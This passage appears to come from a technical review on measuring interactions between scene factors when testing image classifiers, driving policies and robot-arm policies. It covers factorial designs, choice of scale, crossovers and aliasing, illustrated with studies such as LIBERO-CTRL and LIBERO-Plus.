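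Alcorn and colleagues reduced rendering artefacts by buying about 100 digital objects and keeping the best 30. They compared 116 renderings with real photographs that had the same pose and background, and judged that most of the renderings would pass as real if shown alone. They also found photographs on the internet that models misclassified, and reproduced the poses with their digital objects. These checks make it unlikely that the failures are purely artefacts of rendering, but they don't show that failure rates are the same for renderings and real photographs.

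In the most direct test, Leclerc and colleagues built a digital copy of a real room and, for each of several objects, chose five renderings that ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They then arranged the real objects in the same way and photographed them, using a phone app to match the camera's view. The network was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to simulate.

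We can estimate what 85 percent agreement implies for the effect of a factor. Assume that the photograph agrees with the rendering 85 percent of the time whether the rendering was right or wrong, and in every condition. If the network misreads 10 percent of renderings in bright light and 20 percent in dim light, the expected error rates for photographs are

bright: 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 22 percent

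dim: 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 29 percent

The 10-point effect shrinks to 7 points. This result depends on strong assumptions, and the effect could be larger or smaller if agreement were worse in dim light than in bright light. But the example shows that a renderer can predict individual failures fairly well and still get the size of an effect wrong.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that models that were robust to artificial changes were often little or no more robust to natural differences between collections of photographs. The artificial changes, such as noise and simulated weather, were made to finished pictures, so the finding doesn't apply directly to rendered objects. But it does show that a model's success on a controlled test needs to be checked on real photographs.

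The percentages in these experiments describe networks from 2012 to 2022 and aren't estimates for current models that answer questions about pictures. Even MAPS, the 2026 collection by Galella and colleagues, tests ImageNet classifiers. *E3VS-Bench* (2026) tests newer models in 3D scenes, but the models have to change the viewpoint themselves to find the answer to a question. Gemini 3.0 Flash did much better than the other models, most of which scored only slightly above a random baseline. GPT 5.1 was at a disadvantage because *E3VS-Bench* removed the questions GPT 5.1 could answer from the starting viewpoint, without doing the same for its competitors.

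A low score on this benchmark could mean that a model chose a poor viewpoint or misread the scene from a good one. To isolate the effect of viewpoint, researchers would have to choose the viewpoints themselves and ask the model the same question about the same object from each one.

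## What an interaction is and which experiments can detect it

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. For example, when Leclerc and colleagues rendered a digital orange, the effect of zooming in depended on the background. An experiment that only changes one factor at a time from a single starting scene can't detect an interaction.

### A difference of differences

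The four-cell example had accuracies of 0.90 in bright light and 0.80 in dim light for upright objects, and 0.60 and 0.40 for tilted ones. The interaction between light and pose is the change due to dim light when the object is tilted, minus the change due to dim light when it is upright:

interaction = (0.40 − 0.60) − (0.80 − 0.90) = −0.10

The drop from dim light is 10 points larger for tilted objects than for upright ones. The drop from tilting is also 10 points larger in dim light (40 points) than in bright light (30 points). "Tilted objects are more sensitive to dim light" and "poorly lit objects are more sensitive to tilting" are therefore the same finding.

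With three factors, we can compute the interaction between light and pose separately at each level of the third factor, for example on a plain and on a cluttered background. The three-factor interaction is the difference between the two results. Suppose a classifier recognises a mug with a decision margin of 5, and dim light, tilting and clutter each lower the margin by 2. Any one change leaves a margin of 3 and any two leave 1, so tests that change only one or two factors would find no errors. All three changes together lower the margin to −1, and the classifier fails. If we score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, light and pose don't interact on the plain background, because all four answers are correct. On the cluttered background, only the tilted mug in dim light fails, so the interaction is (0 − 1) − (1 − 1) = −1.

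Interactions are harder to estimate than single effects because more cells contribute sampling error. With a different set of 400 objects in each cell and accuracies near 50 percent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points for a difference between two cells, 5 points for a two-factor interaction and 7 points for a three-factor one. Using the same objects in every cell usually reduces these standard errors.

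*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) gives an example from health research. Among people who did not currently smoke, a high body mass index and a second risk factor together raised the relative risk by 0.30 less than the sum of their separate effects (95 percent confidence interval −0.64 to 0.03). Among current smokers, they raised it by 1.11 more than the sum (−0.12 to 2.35). The change of sign suggests a three-factor interaction, but both intervals include zero, so neither two-factor result is clearly different from zero.

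### How the size depends on the scale

An interaction is a departure from what the separate effects would predict, and those effects can reasonably be combined in several ways. The four predictions below are for accuracy on tilted objects in dim light, each calculated from the other three combinations of pose and lighting. The observed accuracy is 0.40.

| Way of combining the effects | Predicted accuracy |
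|---|---|
| Add the losses in accuracy | 0.50 |
| Multiply the survival rates | 0.53 |
| Add the changes in log-odds | 0.40 |
| Multiply the increases in error rate | 0.20 |

The first prediction starts at 0.90 and subtracts 0.10 for dim light and 0.30 for tilting, which gives 0.50. The second multiplies 0.90 by the share of correct answers that remain under each change, which is 89 percent for dim light (0.80 / 0.90) and 67 percent for tilting. This gives 0.53.

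The third prediction uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of an error. The odds are 9 for upright objects in bright light, 4 for upright objects in dim light, and 1.5 for tilted objects in bright light. Dim light divides the odds by 2.25 and tilting divides them by 6. Applying both gives 9 / (2.25 × 6) = 0.67, which is an accuracy of 0.40. The last prediction starts from a 10 percent error rate, which dim light doubles and tilting quadruples, giving an error rate of 80 percent.

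So the same four numbers support three different conclusions. Dim light harms tilted objects more than upright ones if we count the points lost, and harms both equally if we use log-odds. If we compare error rates, it harms tilted objects less, because it multiplies their errors by 1.5 and those of upright objects by 2.

This happens whenever one quantity has a curved relationship to another. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive. Increasing the speed by 10 kilometres per hour saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60.

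The decision margin explains why log-odds often suit classifiers. Accuracy is the share of objects whose margin is above zero. Suppose the margins follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve, and dim light lowers every margin by the same amount in either pose. The log-odds then fall by the same amount in both poses, here 0.81. Upright objects lose only 10 points because few of them have margins close to zero, while tilted objects lose 20 because many do. The log-odds match exactly only if the distribution is logistic. Under a normal distribution, the predicted accuracy for tilted objects in dim light would be 0.43 instead of 0.40, a difference that a test with a few hundred objects could hardly detect.

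The choice of scale should depend on the purpose. Differences in accuracy are needed to estimate how many errors a lamp would prevent, whatever the mechanism. Multiplying survival rates suits a system in which dim light and tilting cause failures independently, for example by disabling separate stages that must both work. Log-odds or margins are better for testing whether their effects are additive inside the classifier.

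Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, discuss a lung cancer study in which the choice of scale had practical consequences. Compared with non-smokers not exposed to asbestos, people who only smoked had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed only to asbestos 10.2 times, and people exposed to both 43.1 times. Multiplying the separate risks predicts 221.3 times the risk for people exposed to both, while adding the increases predicts 30.9. The observed risk was significantly below the multiplicative prediction but not significantly above the additive one.

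The study was meant to inform policy on whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. Berrington de González and Cox reason that the workers did not, because the data were consistent with smoking adding about the same absolute risk for people with and without asbestos exposure. But the study was so imprecise that it could easily have missed a substantial interaction on the additive scale. Smoking added an estimated 20.7 to the relative risk of unexposed people and 32.9 to that of exposed people, and the confidence interval for the relative risk of people with both exposures ran from 20.1 to 88.6.

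They also warn against choosing a scale merely because it makes an interaction disappear. For example, effects on the cube root of accuracy might be additive but would have no clear use.

### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can't rise above 100 percent or fall below zero, so a factor has less room to change it near either end. The table shows how accuracy changes when dim light always divides the odds of a correct answer by 2.25.

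| Accuracy in bright light | Accuracy in dim light | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.8% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 10% | 4.7% | 5.3 |
| 3% | 1.4% | 1.6 |

This table shows no interaction in log-odds, yet the accuracy loss ranges from about 1 to 20 points. A researcher who tested dim light on easy, moderate and very hard poses could report that lighting matters only for moderate ones.

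A ceiling on accuracy can also hide an interaction. If accuracy falls from 99.9 to 99.0 percent for upright objects and from 60.0 to 59.1 percent for tilted ones, both lose 0.9 points. But errors become ten times as frequent on upright objects and only about 2 percent more frequent on tilted ones. The tenfold increase could be alarming for a system that handles millions of upright objects.

Once accuracy reaches zero, it can't show further harm, and its log-odds are infinite. The decision margin can keep falling even after every answer is wrong.

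### Interactions that no change of scale removes

In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) asked which conclusions hold on every reasonable scale. The example was a memory experiment in which the probability of a correct answer fell faster over time in one condition than in another. Loftus drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to that probability, and on all of them better information meant more correct answers. With two of the curves, quality also declined faster in the same condition, with the third it declined equally in both, and with the fourth it declined faster in the other condition.

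A rescaling that preserves order, as these curves do, is called monotone. The interaction in the four-cell example is removable because converting accuracy to log-odds, a monotone rescaling, eliminates it. Any interaction in a two-by-two table is removable if each factor's effect has the same direction at both levels of the other factor.

A crossover is an interaction in which a factor's effect changes sign. Suppose dim light lowers accuracy on upright glossy tins from 90 to 80 percent but raises it on tilted ones from 50 to 60 percent, because a bright lamp causes glare on the tilted lids. Any strictly increasing rescaling of accuracy preserves the order of these values, so dim light still lowers the score for upright tins and raises it for tilted ones, and the two effects cannot be equal.

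A graph can fail to show a crossover, depending on which factor is on the horizontal axis. If accuracy on the tilted tins rose from 40 to 50 percent instead, the lines for each pose would not cross in a graph with light on the horizontal axis, but the lines for bright and dim light would cross in a graph with pose on that axis. An analyst should therefore check the sign of each factor's effect at every level of the other.

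Berrington de González and Cox found crossovers relatively rare in health research, but give an example from a large study of British women. A type of hormone therapy was associated with 1.54 times the usual risk of endometrial cancer among women of normal weight and 0.67 times the risk among obese women. They also argue that averaging very different effects can produce a meaningless number. In the original tin example, the average effect of dim light over the two poses is zero, which describes neither pose. Zero is still the right forecast of the overall effect on a sorting line where the poses are equally common.

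Designs with at least three levels of each factor can detect other interactions that no rescaling can remove, even if no effect changes sign. These accuracies come from an abstract example by Loftus, with poses and light levels as labels.

| Pose | Dim | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Turned | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Tipped over | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

If the factors were additive on some scale, every pose and every light level would have a score, and a higher total would mean higher accuracy. Two comparisons from the table then give

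upright + medium > turned + bright

turned + dim > tipped + medium

Adding these and cancelling "turned" and "medium", which appear on both sides, leaves

upright + dim > tipped + bright

But the accuracies in those cells are 0.50 and 0.55, which contradicts this, so no monotone scale can make the factors additive. Measurement theorists call this test double cancellation. If the last cell were 0.40 instead of 0.55, the contradiction would disappear. With real data, a researcher would also have to show that the 5-point difference was not due to chance.

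Many researchers seem unaware of these limits. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed examples of interactions to 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, and only four recognised a removable interaction as removable. The team also classified 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*: only four were clear crossovers, 20 were removable, and 42 were borderline cases in which one factor seemed to have no effect at one level of the other.

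Suppose a classifier recognises every upright object in both bright and dim light, but its accuracy on tilted objects changes with the lighting. Lighting then seems to matter only for tilted objects. If it had exactly zero effect on upright objects, this pattern would remain after rescaling. But a small effect is very hard to detect when accuracy is already at 100%, so the pattern should be treated with caution.

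Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest trying several plausible scales, or matching the groups before applying the second factor. For classifiers, researchers could choose upright and tilted objects with similar margins in bright light, then dim the light for both. If the tilted objects still lost more margin, a lower starting margin could not be the reason. However, this selection would favor unusually hard upright objects and unusually easy tilted ones.

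Psychologists worry about scales mainly because they can't observe the strength of a memory directly. Researchers can read a classifier's margin directly, so they can check whether effects add up there. But the result applies only to the margin, and the same effects may interact in an earlier layer.

A removable interaction can still matter a lot. Engineers at the bearing manufacturer SKF tested a new heat treatment and a new shape for the bearing's outer ring. The standard bearing had a relative life of 18. The heat treatment alone raised this to 21 and the new shape alone to 23, but together they raised it to 106. Both changes helped in every comparison, so some monotone transformation of bearing life would make their effects additive. But an engineer who tested the changes separately would have expected a life of about 26 from combining them, and might have abandoned both.

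### Which combinations to test

With nine factors at five levels each, a one-factor-at-a-time design tests the canonical setting and four changes to each factor, or 1 + 9 × 4 = 37 settings. A full factorial design tests every combination, or 5⁹ = 1,953,125 settings. At one picture per second, each object would take 37 seconds with the first design and almost 23 days with the second.

Researchers can also test every pair of factors while keeping the other seven at their canonical values. There are 36 pairs with 4 × 4 joint changes each, so this adds 576 settings to the original 37, for a total of 613. These tests can detect every two-factor interaction around the canonical setting, but they would miss the mug failure that needed three changes.

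Factorial designs also use observations more efficiently. Suppose a team can photograph eight equal batches of objects and wants to study three factors at two levels each. If it changes one factor at a time, it could photograph two batches in the canonical setting and two with each change, then estimate each effect by comparing two batches with two others. In a factorial design with one batch per combination, it would compare four batches with four others for every effect, which halves the variance of the estimate if the batches vary equally. However, the factorial estimate is an average effect over the other factors, while the one-at-a-time estimate is a canonical gap.

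Reducing every factor to two levels makes full designs more practical, since nine factors then have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. But two levels can't reveal some patterns, such as accuracy falling at a medium distance and recovering farther away. Researchers who want many levels can instead test a sample of combinations spread across the factors' ranges, such as a Latin hypercube sample.

### Fractional designs and aliasing

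A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. Consider light, pose and background at two levels each. A half fraction could use these four of the eight combinations:

| Light | Pose | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Upright | Old | 0.90 |
| Dim | Upright | New | 0.80 |
| Bright | Tilted | New | 0.60 |
| Dim | Tilted | Old | 0.40 |

Each level of each factor appears twice, so the design looks balanced. If the background has no effect, the accuracies are the same as in the original four-cell example. They average 0.70 with the new background and 0.65 with the old one, so the new background appears to raise accuracy by 5 points.

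The error comes from aliasing, which means that the experiment's design makes two effects impossible to separate. In these four combinations, the background is new whenever exactly one of light and pose has changed. Comparing the two backgrounds therefore measures the interaction between light and pose, apart from its sign and a factor of two, so half of the 10-point interaction shows up as an effect of the background.

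Testing the other four combinations would produce the opposite error, and the new background would seem to lower accuracy by 5 points. The two errors cancel when the researcher combines both halves into a full factorial. In this example, the researcher can also remove the error without more pictures by analyzing the original four cells on the log-odds scale. Light and pose don't interact on that scale, and the estimated background effect is exactly zero.

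Larger fractions reduce aliasing. With nine two-level factors, 32 well-chosen combinations can separate the main effects from two-factor interactions, though some of those interactions remain aliased with one another. With 128 combinations, the two-factor interactions can also be separated from one another. Both designs rely on the assumption that interactions among many factors are rare or small, because some of these are aliased with the effects of interest.

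The assumption has often worked well in engineering. In one chemical experiment with four factors, testing half of the 16 combinations identified the same important effects as testing all of them. Temperature, concentration and stirring rate mattered, while pressure had little effect. One large estimate from the half experiment could have been an interaction between temperature and concentration or between pressure and stirring rate. The analysts preferred the first explanation because temperature and concentration each had large effects of their own, and the full experiment supported that choice.

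There is less reason to trust the assumption for classifiers, because an answer changes abruptly when the margin crosses zero. The model gets the mug from the three-factor example wrong only when dim light, tilt and the new, cluttered background are combined. The half fraction in the table leaves out that combination, so the researcher would see four correct answers and no effects. If the researcher measured the mug's margins instead, they would be 5, 1, 1 and 1. Provided the factors were additive on that scale, the researcher could recover the three separate effects of 2 points each and predict the failure.

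Testing one factor at a time is enough when the other factors never change, as in the warehouse with upright parcels, or when a researcher is investigating a single error. It is also a quick first check for large effects. When only a few trials are possible, changing one setting at a time can work well for improving a system, as long as random variation is small and the effects are roughly additive. None of these uses justifies adding the separate losses to predict performance when all the factors change at once.

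### Holding one kind of variation fixed

Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation*, reversed the usual design by letting several properties vary together and measuring how much easier recognition became when they held one fixed. They varied the size and position of digital cars, ships, motorcycles and animals, and rotated them both in the plane of the picture and in depth, which brings another side of the object into view. At the highest of four difficulty levels, size and position varied by up to 60 percent and both rotations by up to 90 degrees in either direction.

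The four-cell example shows how this design differs from one-at-a-time testing. Assume that each factor, when it varies, takes its two levels equally often.

| | Pose | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost when only this factor varies | 15 | 5 |
| Points regained when only this factor is fixed | 17.5 | 7.5 |

When both lighting and pose vary, accuracy averages 67.5 percent. Keeping every object upright raises it to 85 percent, a gain of 17.5 points. This gain is larger than the 15-point loss from varying pose alone because fixing the pose also removes its interaction with lighting. Without an interaction, the gain and the loss would be equal. With more than two factors, a difference between a factor's gain and loss means that it interacts with at least one of the others, but doesn't identify which.

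Across ten experiments, 89 people took part. In the main experiments, each picture appeared for 25 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and a noise pattern, and participants chose one of four categories. On natural backgrounds at the highest level of variation, removing rotation in depth raised accuracy by about 20 points compared with varying everything. Keeping the object in the centre helped least, and fixing its size or its rotation in the plane had intermediate effects.

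Accuracy was much higher on plain grey backgrounds. Without rotation in depth, it stayed at about 95 percent at every level, falling by less than 5 points from the easiest to the hardest. With only position fixed, it fell by more than 10 points. These differences are smaller than those on natural backgrounds, but a ceiling effect could explain this. A fall from 95 to 88 percent is about as large in log-odds as a fall from 70 to 47 percent.

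The ceiling was more obvious in a simpler task, where Kheradpisheh and colleagues asked people only to tell cars from animals. On grey backgrounds, accuracy averaged about 95 percent, and which variation was fixed made no significant difference. On natural backgrounds, differences of almost 15 points appeared at high levels of variation. From the grey-background experiment alone, a reader might have concluded that all four variations were equally harmless.

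The team also tested AlexNet and a 19-layer network from 2014. Like humans, both were most accurate on pictures without rotation in depth and least accurate when only position was fixed. When just one property varied, the networks were right on nearly 100 percent of pictures at every level. Changes in size and rotation in depth still caused slightly more errors than the other variations, but the differences were far clearer in the reverse design, where the task was hard enough for accuracy to differ more.

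For each condition and level, Kheradpisheh and colleagues trained a new simple classifier on the networks' internal activity, using 1,200 pictures with the same variations as the test. Fixing a property therefore made both the training task and the test easier, so the network results don't measure how well a classifier performs on a kind of variation it wasn't trained on. The human participants, however, saw all the fixed-property conditions mixed together.

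Kheradpisheh and colleagues conclude that the variations did not combine linearly in their effects on people's accuracy and reaction time. Their experiments support this for accuracy measured as a percentage, but they did not estimate the interactions between particular pairs of properties or test whether those interactions persisted in log-odds. Doing so would require pictures in which two properties vary while the other two stay fixed, which the study did not include.

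## Interactions measured between scene factors

Few studies of classifiers measure how scene factors interact. Ibrahim and colleagues rendered millions of images with two or more factors varied but did not report accuracy for the pairs. Leclerc and colleagues varied zoom and background together, but only for one object, an orange. The largest tests of combined changes use programs that steer simulated cars or robot arms, and some of the changes in those tests are not visual.

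### Rotated objects on upright backgrounds

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 classifiers on 17 digital objects, such as a tractor and a park bench. They rotated each object in two-degree steps around three axes, against two photographs of suitable surroundings and against plain grey. The lamp settings didn't depend on the background, so changing the background didn't change the light on the object. Unusual poses lowered accuracy by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, depending on the network.

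Abbas and Deny tested how the background affects the recognition of rotated objects by comparing pictures in which only the object was turned, in the plane of the picture, with pictures that were turned as a whole. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright. The strongest networks, which included versions of Noisy Student (trained on 300 million pictures) and SWAG (trained on 3.6 billion), did better when the background turned with the object. The strongest networks were also the only ones whose accuracy on unusual poses rose when plain grey replaced the natural backgrounds.

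Abbas and Deny conclude that an upright background helps weaker networks, while the strongest networks suffer from the mismatch between an upright background and a rotated object. As evidence, they report that the weaker networks' accuracy dropped when only the background was rotated.

Noisy Student's training included rotated pictures, which may explain part of the difference. But SWAG also did better on turned photographs, and its training used only cropping and flipping. Abbas and Deny also filled the corners of the turned photographs with grey to hide the cut-off edges. If the pictures with upright backgrounds kept their corners, the turned photographs showed less background, which would have helped the strongest networks regardless of the rotation.

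Turning the background along with the object helps some networks and harms others, so the average effect over all 38 networks might be close to zero.

### Multiplying accuracies

Abbas and Deny also combined rotation with a reduction in size, using only grey backgrounds. Small, rotated objects lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with upright objects of normal size. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the result well:

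accuracy(small and rotated) = accuracy(small) × accuracy(rotated)

This rule resembles the multiplication of survival rates described earlier, but it doesn't divide by the accuracy on normal pictures. The choice of rule matters little when losses are moderate. For a network that is right on 95 percent of normal pictures, 80 percent of small objects and 60 percent of rotated ones, this rule predicts 48 percent accuracy for both changes together. Adding the losses predicts 45 percent, and multiplying survival rates predicts 51 percent. The predictions differ more when losses are severe. If the same network is right on only 50 percent of small objects and 40 percent of rotated ones, this rule predicts 20 percent, while adding the losses predicts −5 percent, which is impossible.

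So size and rotation may still interact despite the good fit. The rule itself implies that reducing an object's size lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points when the object is already hard to recognise. The rule also assumes that the two kinds of error are independent, which overall accuracies can't confirm. If the network failed on the same objects under both changes, accuracy under the combination could be higher than the product.

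More recent work on vision networks provides better designs for such tests. *Beyond the Training Cameras*, a November 2026 study, examines what networks with fixed weights encode about viewing direction. It re-renders the same views while changing the lamp position, object colours or floor one at a time, then with shapes, colours, floor and light all drawn at random. Camera positions, object centres and data splits stay the same in every version. Because the last version changes all four factors together, it can't identify which pair interacts.

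Galella and colleagues' renderer could be used to test individual pairs of factors, because it varies four camera settings, three light settings and two background settings independently. The background settings are hue and saturation, so these tests would show how lighting or viewpoint interacts with background colour but not with clutter.

### Driving in the city at night

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies, programs that turn camera images into steering and throttle commands. They varied five factors in the VISTA simulator: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They changed up to three factors from the training conditions at once. A drive lasted at most 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and the policy succeeded if it reached the end without a failure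 such as leaving the road.

One policy was trained on recordings of dry summer days in rural areas, with cars present. It got its visual information from BLIP-2, a large model pretrained on images and text. The table gives the policy's success rate in percent in dry summer conditions.

| Surroundings | Other road users | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | Cars | 100.0 | 92.1 |
| Rural | Animals | 97.3 | 86.2 |
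| Urban | Cars | 60.6 | 84.8 |
| Urban | Animals | 63.6 | 86.0 |

With cars, darkness lowers success by 7.9 points on rural roads but raises it by 24.2 points in the city. If the separate losses from darkness and the city simply added, success in the city at night would be 52.7 percent, 32 points below the measured rate. Because the effect of darkness changes direction between the two settings (a crossover), no monotone rescaling of the success rates can remove the interaction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard error of the 24-point difference would be about 6 points with 100 independent drives per condition, the number in the study's protocol.

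Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights at night may restore visible edges. But the same policy did much better in the city on rainy days (80.7 percent) than on dry ones (60.6 percent), which street lighting is unlikely to explain. The exception is the low score on dry city days. Hard shadows could be responsible, since rain and darkness both tend to remove them.

Differences between routes could also be responsible. VISTA creates its images by reprojecting recordings of real drives, and the dry daytime recordings from the city may contain sharper bends than the others. Mallak and Maalouf used the same routes for every policy they compared, but the day and night routes could still differ. The similar results with animals are weak confirmation, because the simulator may have placed the animals on the same recorded roads.

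One policy produced all eight results in the table, so a difference in training can't explain the reversal. Training does affect whether the reversal appears, though. Another policy, whose training also included rural nights and dry urban days, succeeded on 87.5 percent of urban daytime drives with animals and 86.8 percent of those at night. The policy could therefore learn from examples to handle whatever made the dry urban days difficult. Either shadows or bends could still be the cause. Driving the same streets in daylight and darkness would show which.

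The results for season and time of day are harder to interpret. Changing from day to night lowered success by 31 points on average. When the season also changed from spring to summer, success fell by 81 points, and when it changed from autumn to summer, by 69. Mallak and Maalouf cite the 81-point drop as evidence that season and time of day strongly reinforce each other.

These large losses come from policies trained in spring or autumn, since each loss is measured relative to a policy's training conditions. The paper describes a spring-trained policy that learned from five recorded drives and an autumn-trained policy that learned from one, while the main summer-trained policies had 14. The 31-point average for night includes summer-trained policies. A weakly trained policy might do badly in summer even by day. To measure the interaction, one would test a single spring-trained policy on spring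 days, spring nights, summer days and summer nights.

Averages by number of changes have a similar problem. The BLIP-2 policy averaged 89.0 percent with one change, 87.6 with two and 89.8 with three. Mallak and Maalouf treat the rise from two changes to three as a sign that the effects don't simply add up, but it disappears when dry urban days are excluded, which leaves averages of about 96, 92 and 90 percent. Dry urban days are one of the five conditions with one change, one of the seven with two and none of the three with three.

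### Pairing single changes with their combination

Differences between routes would matter less if every change started from the same situation. Sawada and Kasahara (2026) built such a test, LIBERO-CTRL, in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*. It uses LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The policies under test receive camera images and a written instruction, and they return movements. The method, called paired evaluation, has three steps:

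1. For each of 40 tasks, choose ten starting states at random, and assign each one a fixed setting for six changes: camera position, lighting, image quality, the arm's starting pose, errors in carrying out commands, and the wording of the instruction.
2. Run the policy from each of the 400 starting states six times, with one change applied each time.
3. Run it again from each state with all six changes applied together, at exactly the same settings.

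Sawada and Kasahara repeated this at three levels of severity for six policies and compared three success rates:

independent prediction = S₁ × S₂ × … × S₆

single-change survival = share of starting states that succeed in all six single-change runs

combined success = share of starting states that succeed with all changes together

Here S₁ to S₆ are the success rates under each change alone. The first two quantities differ when the same starting states fail under several changes. If two changes each cause 25 failures among 100 starting states, the independent prediction is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 successes under both. If the same 25 states fail each time, 75 survive both tests, but if the failures don't overlap, only 50 do. For the five policies that could still succeed under combined changes, single-change survival was above the independent prediction at every severity, so the failures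 tended to overlap.

The comparison between the second and third quantities shows what happens when the changes occur together. A starting state is an emergent failure if the policy succeeds under every single change but fails under the combination. It is a compensated success if the policy fails under at least one single change but succeeds under the combination. The difference in success rates is then

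combined success − single-change survival = compensated successes − emergent failures

with both terms on the right given as shares of all starting states.

The results for OpenVLA-OFT, a policy with 7.5 billion parameters, show why the two shares need separate reporting. At medium severity, 54 of the 400 starting states (13.50 percent) were emergent failures and 55 (13.75 percent) were compensated successes. The net difference was one state, or 0.25 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6.00 to +6.51). In total, 109 outcomes differed from what the single-change runs implied, but they nearly cancel in the overall rates, so the combination would appear to add nothing to the single changes.

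Testing one change at a time can miss most of the failures that occur when changes are combined. A policy called VLA-JEPA failed on 52 starting states when all six mild changes were present, but it had passed every single-change test on 39 of them.

Neither an emergent failure nor a compensated success proves that the changes interact inside the policy. The mug that a classifier misread only when it was dimly lit, tilted and in front of clutter would count as an emergent failure, although the three effects just added up in the decision margin. Added effects can also produce a compensated success if one of the changes helps. A lamp that lowers a robot's safety margin from 1 to −1 causes a failure, but a starting pose closer to the object may add 2 and restore success. Both outcomes depart from the rule that a robot fails under a combination of changes exactly when it fails under at least one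 of them alone. That rule is useful for planning tests, but it's only one possible definition of "no interaction".

Randomness can also produce emergent failures and compensated successes, and three of the six policies choose their actions partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara therefore repeated all their runs with new random seeds. The share of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 percentage points and that of compensated successes by at most 2.75. They conclude that randomness alone doesn't explain the pattern.

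This check is limited because chance alone would also produce stable shares. A policy that succeeds at random on 90 percent of runs, whatever the conditions, would pass all six single-change tests for about 53 percent of the starting states. About 42 percent of the states would count as compensated successes and 5 percent as emergent failures, and a repetition would give nearly the same numbers. A better check would test whether the same starting states change outcome again. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three random policies, so this objection doesn't apply to its 109 changed outcomes, though some may be close attempts whose outcome any slight disturbance would change.

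The net difference was less stable. For the policy π0.5 at medium severity, it went from −7.0 points, which was statistically distinguishable from zero, to −3.0 in the repetition. Results near zero success also reveal little about interactions. PredVLA, a very small policy, failed almost every combined test largely because rewording the instruction was enough to make it fail, so an interaction could hardly lower its success rate further.

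### Pairs of changes in LIBERO-Plus

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and each of their 15 pairs. Testing pairs can show which changes combine badly, which a test of all six together can't. The model succeeded on 97.1 percent of runs with no change, 85.8 percent with new background textures, 82.1 percent with altered lighting, 71.5 percent with image noise and 57.3 percent with a moved camera. The other two changes were to the layout of objects and the arm's starting pose.

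The table compares the success rates for pairs of visual changes with three predictions calculated from those figures.

| Pair | Observed | Losses added | Survival rates multiplied | Log-odds added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and light | 67.1 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 45.2 |
| Background and camera | 37.7 | 46.0 | 50.6 | 19.4 |
| Background and noise | 51.1 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31.1 |
| Light and camera | 39.7 | 42.3 | 48.4 | 15.5 |
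| Light and noise | 54.0 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 25.6 |
| Camera and noise | 36.7 | 31.7 | 42.2 | 9.1 |

Fei and colleagues measure interaction with a covariance calculated among successful runs. If s₀₀ is the success rate without changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates under each single change, and s₁₁ the rate under both, their measure simplifies to

gap = (s₁₁ × s₀₀ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

The gap is zero when survival rates multiply, so it tests the prediction in the fourth column. The gap is negative for all 15 pairs, and Fei and colleagues conclude from this that robustness can't be broken down into separate parts.

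The other columns don't support such a general conclusion. Eight of the 15 pairs do better than adding losses predicts, and seven do worse. All 15 do better than adding log-odds predicts, but those predictions are sensitive to the few failures that occur without any change. If the success rate without any change were 95 percent instead of 97.1, the log-odds prediction for background and light would rise from 45 to 59 percent.

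Every pair of changes gave a lower success rate than either change alone, so none of these interactions is a crossover like the one in the driving study. Some still matter in practice. New background textures lowered the success rate by 11 points with the usual camera position and by about 20 when the camera had moved. The extra loss of 8 points is nearly five standard errors from zero if the runs were independent.

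Twelve of the 15 pairs had p-values below 0.05, and the other three all involved lighting. Those three results don't show that lighting combines harmlessly with the other changes, because Fei and colleagues applied a chi-square test to the numbers of successes alone. This ignores the fixed total of 2,000 runs and overstates the uncertainty. A test that also uses the failures gives p-values below 0.05 for all three, also assuming independent runs.

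Unlike Sawada and Kasahara, Fei and colleagues report only the overall success rate for each pair, so their results can't show how many outcomes changed in opposite directions.

### Low scores under combined changes

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) extends the robot tests to 42 kinds of change, 20 of which happen while the robot is already moving. Its creators tested five policies on 20 combinations of two or three changes, using eight tasks. They compared each combined success rate with the lowest rate under any of its changes alone:

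weakest-single gap = combined success − lowest single-change success

A negative gap doesn't by itself establish an interaction, because independent failures also accumulate. If a policy succeeds 80 percent of the time under one change and 70 percent under another, and the failures are independent, it should succeed 56 percent of the time under both changes, a gap of −14 points from the lower single-change rate.

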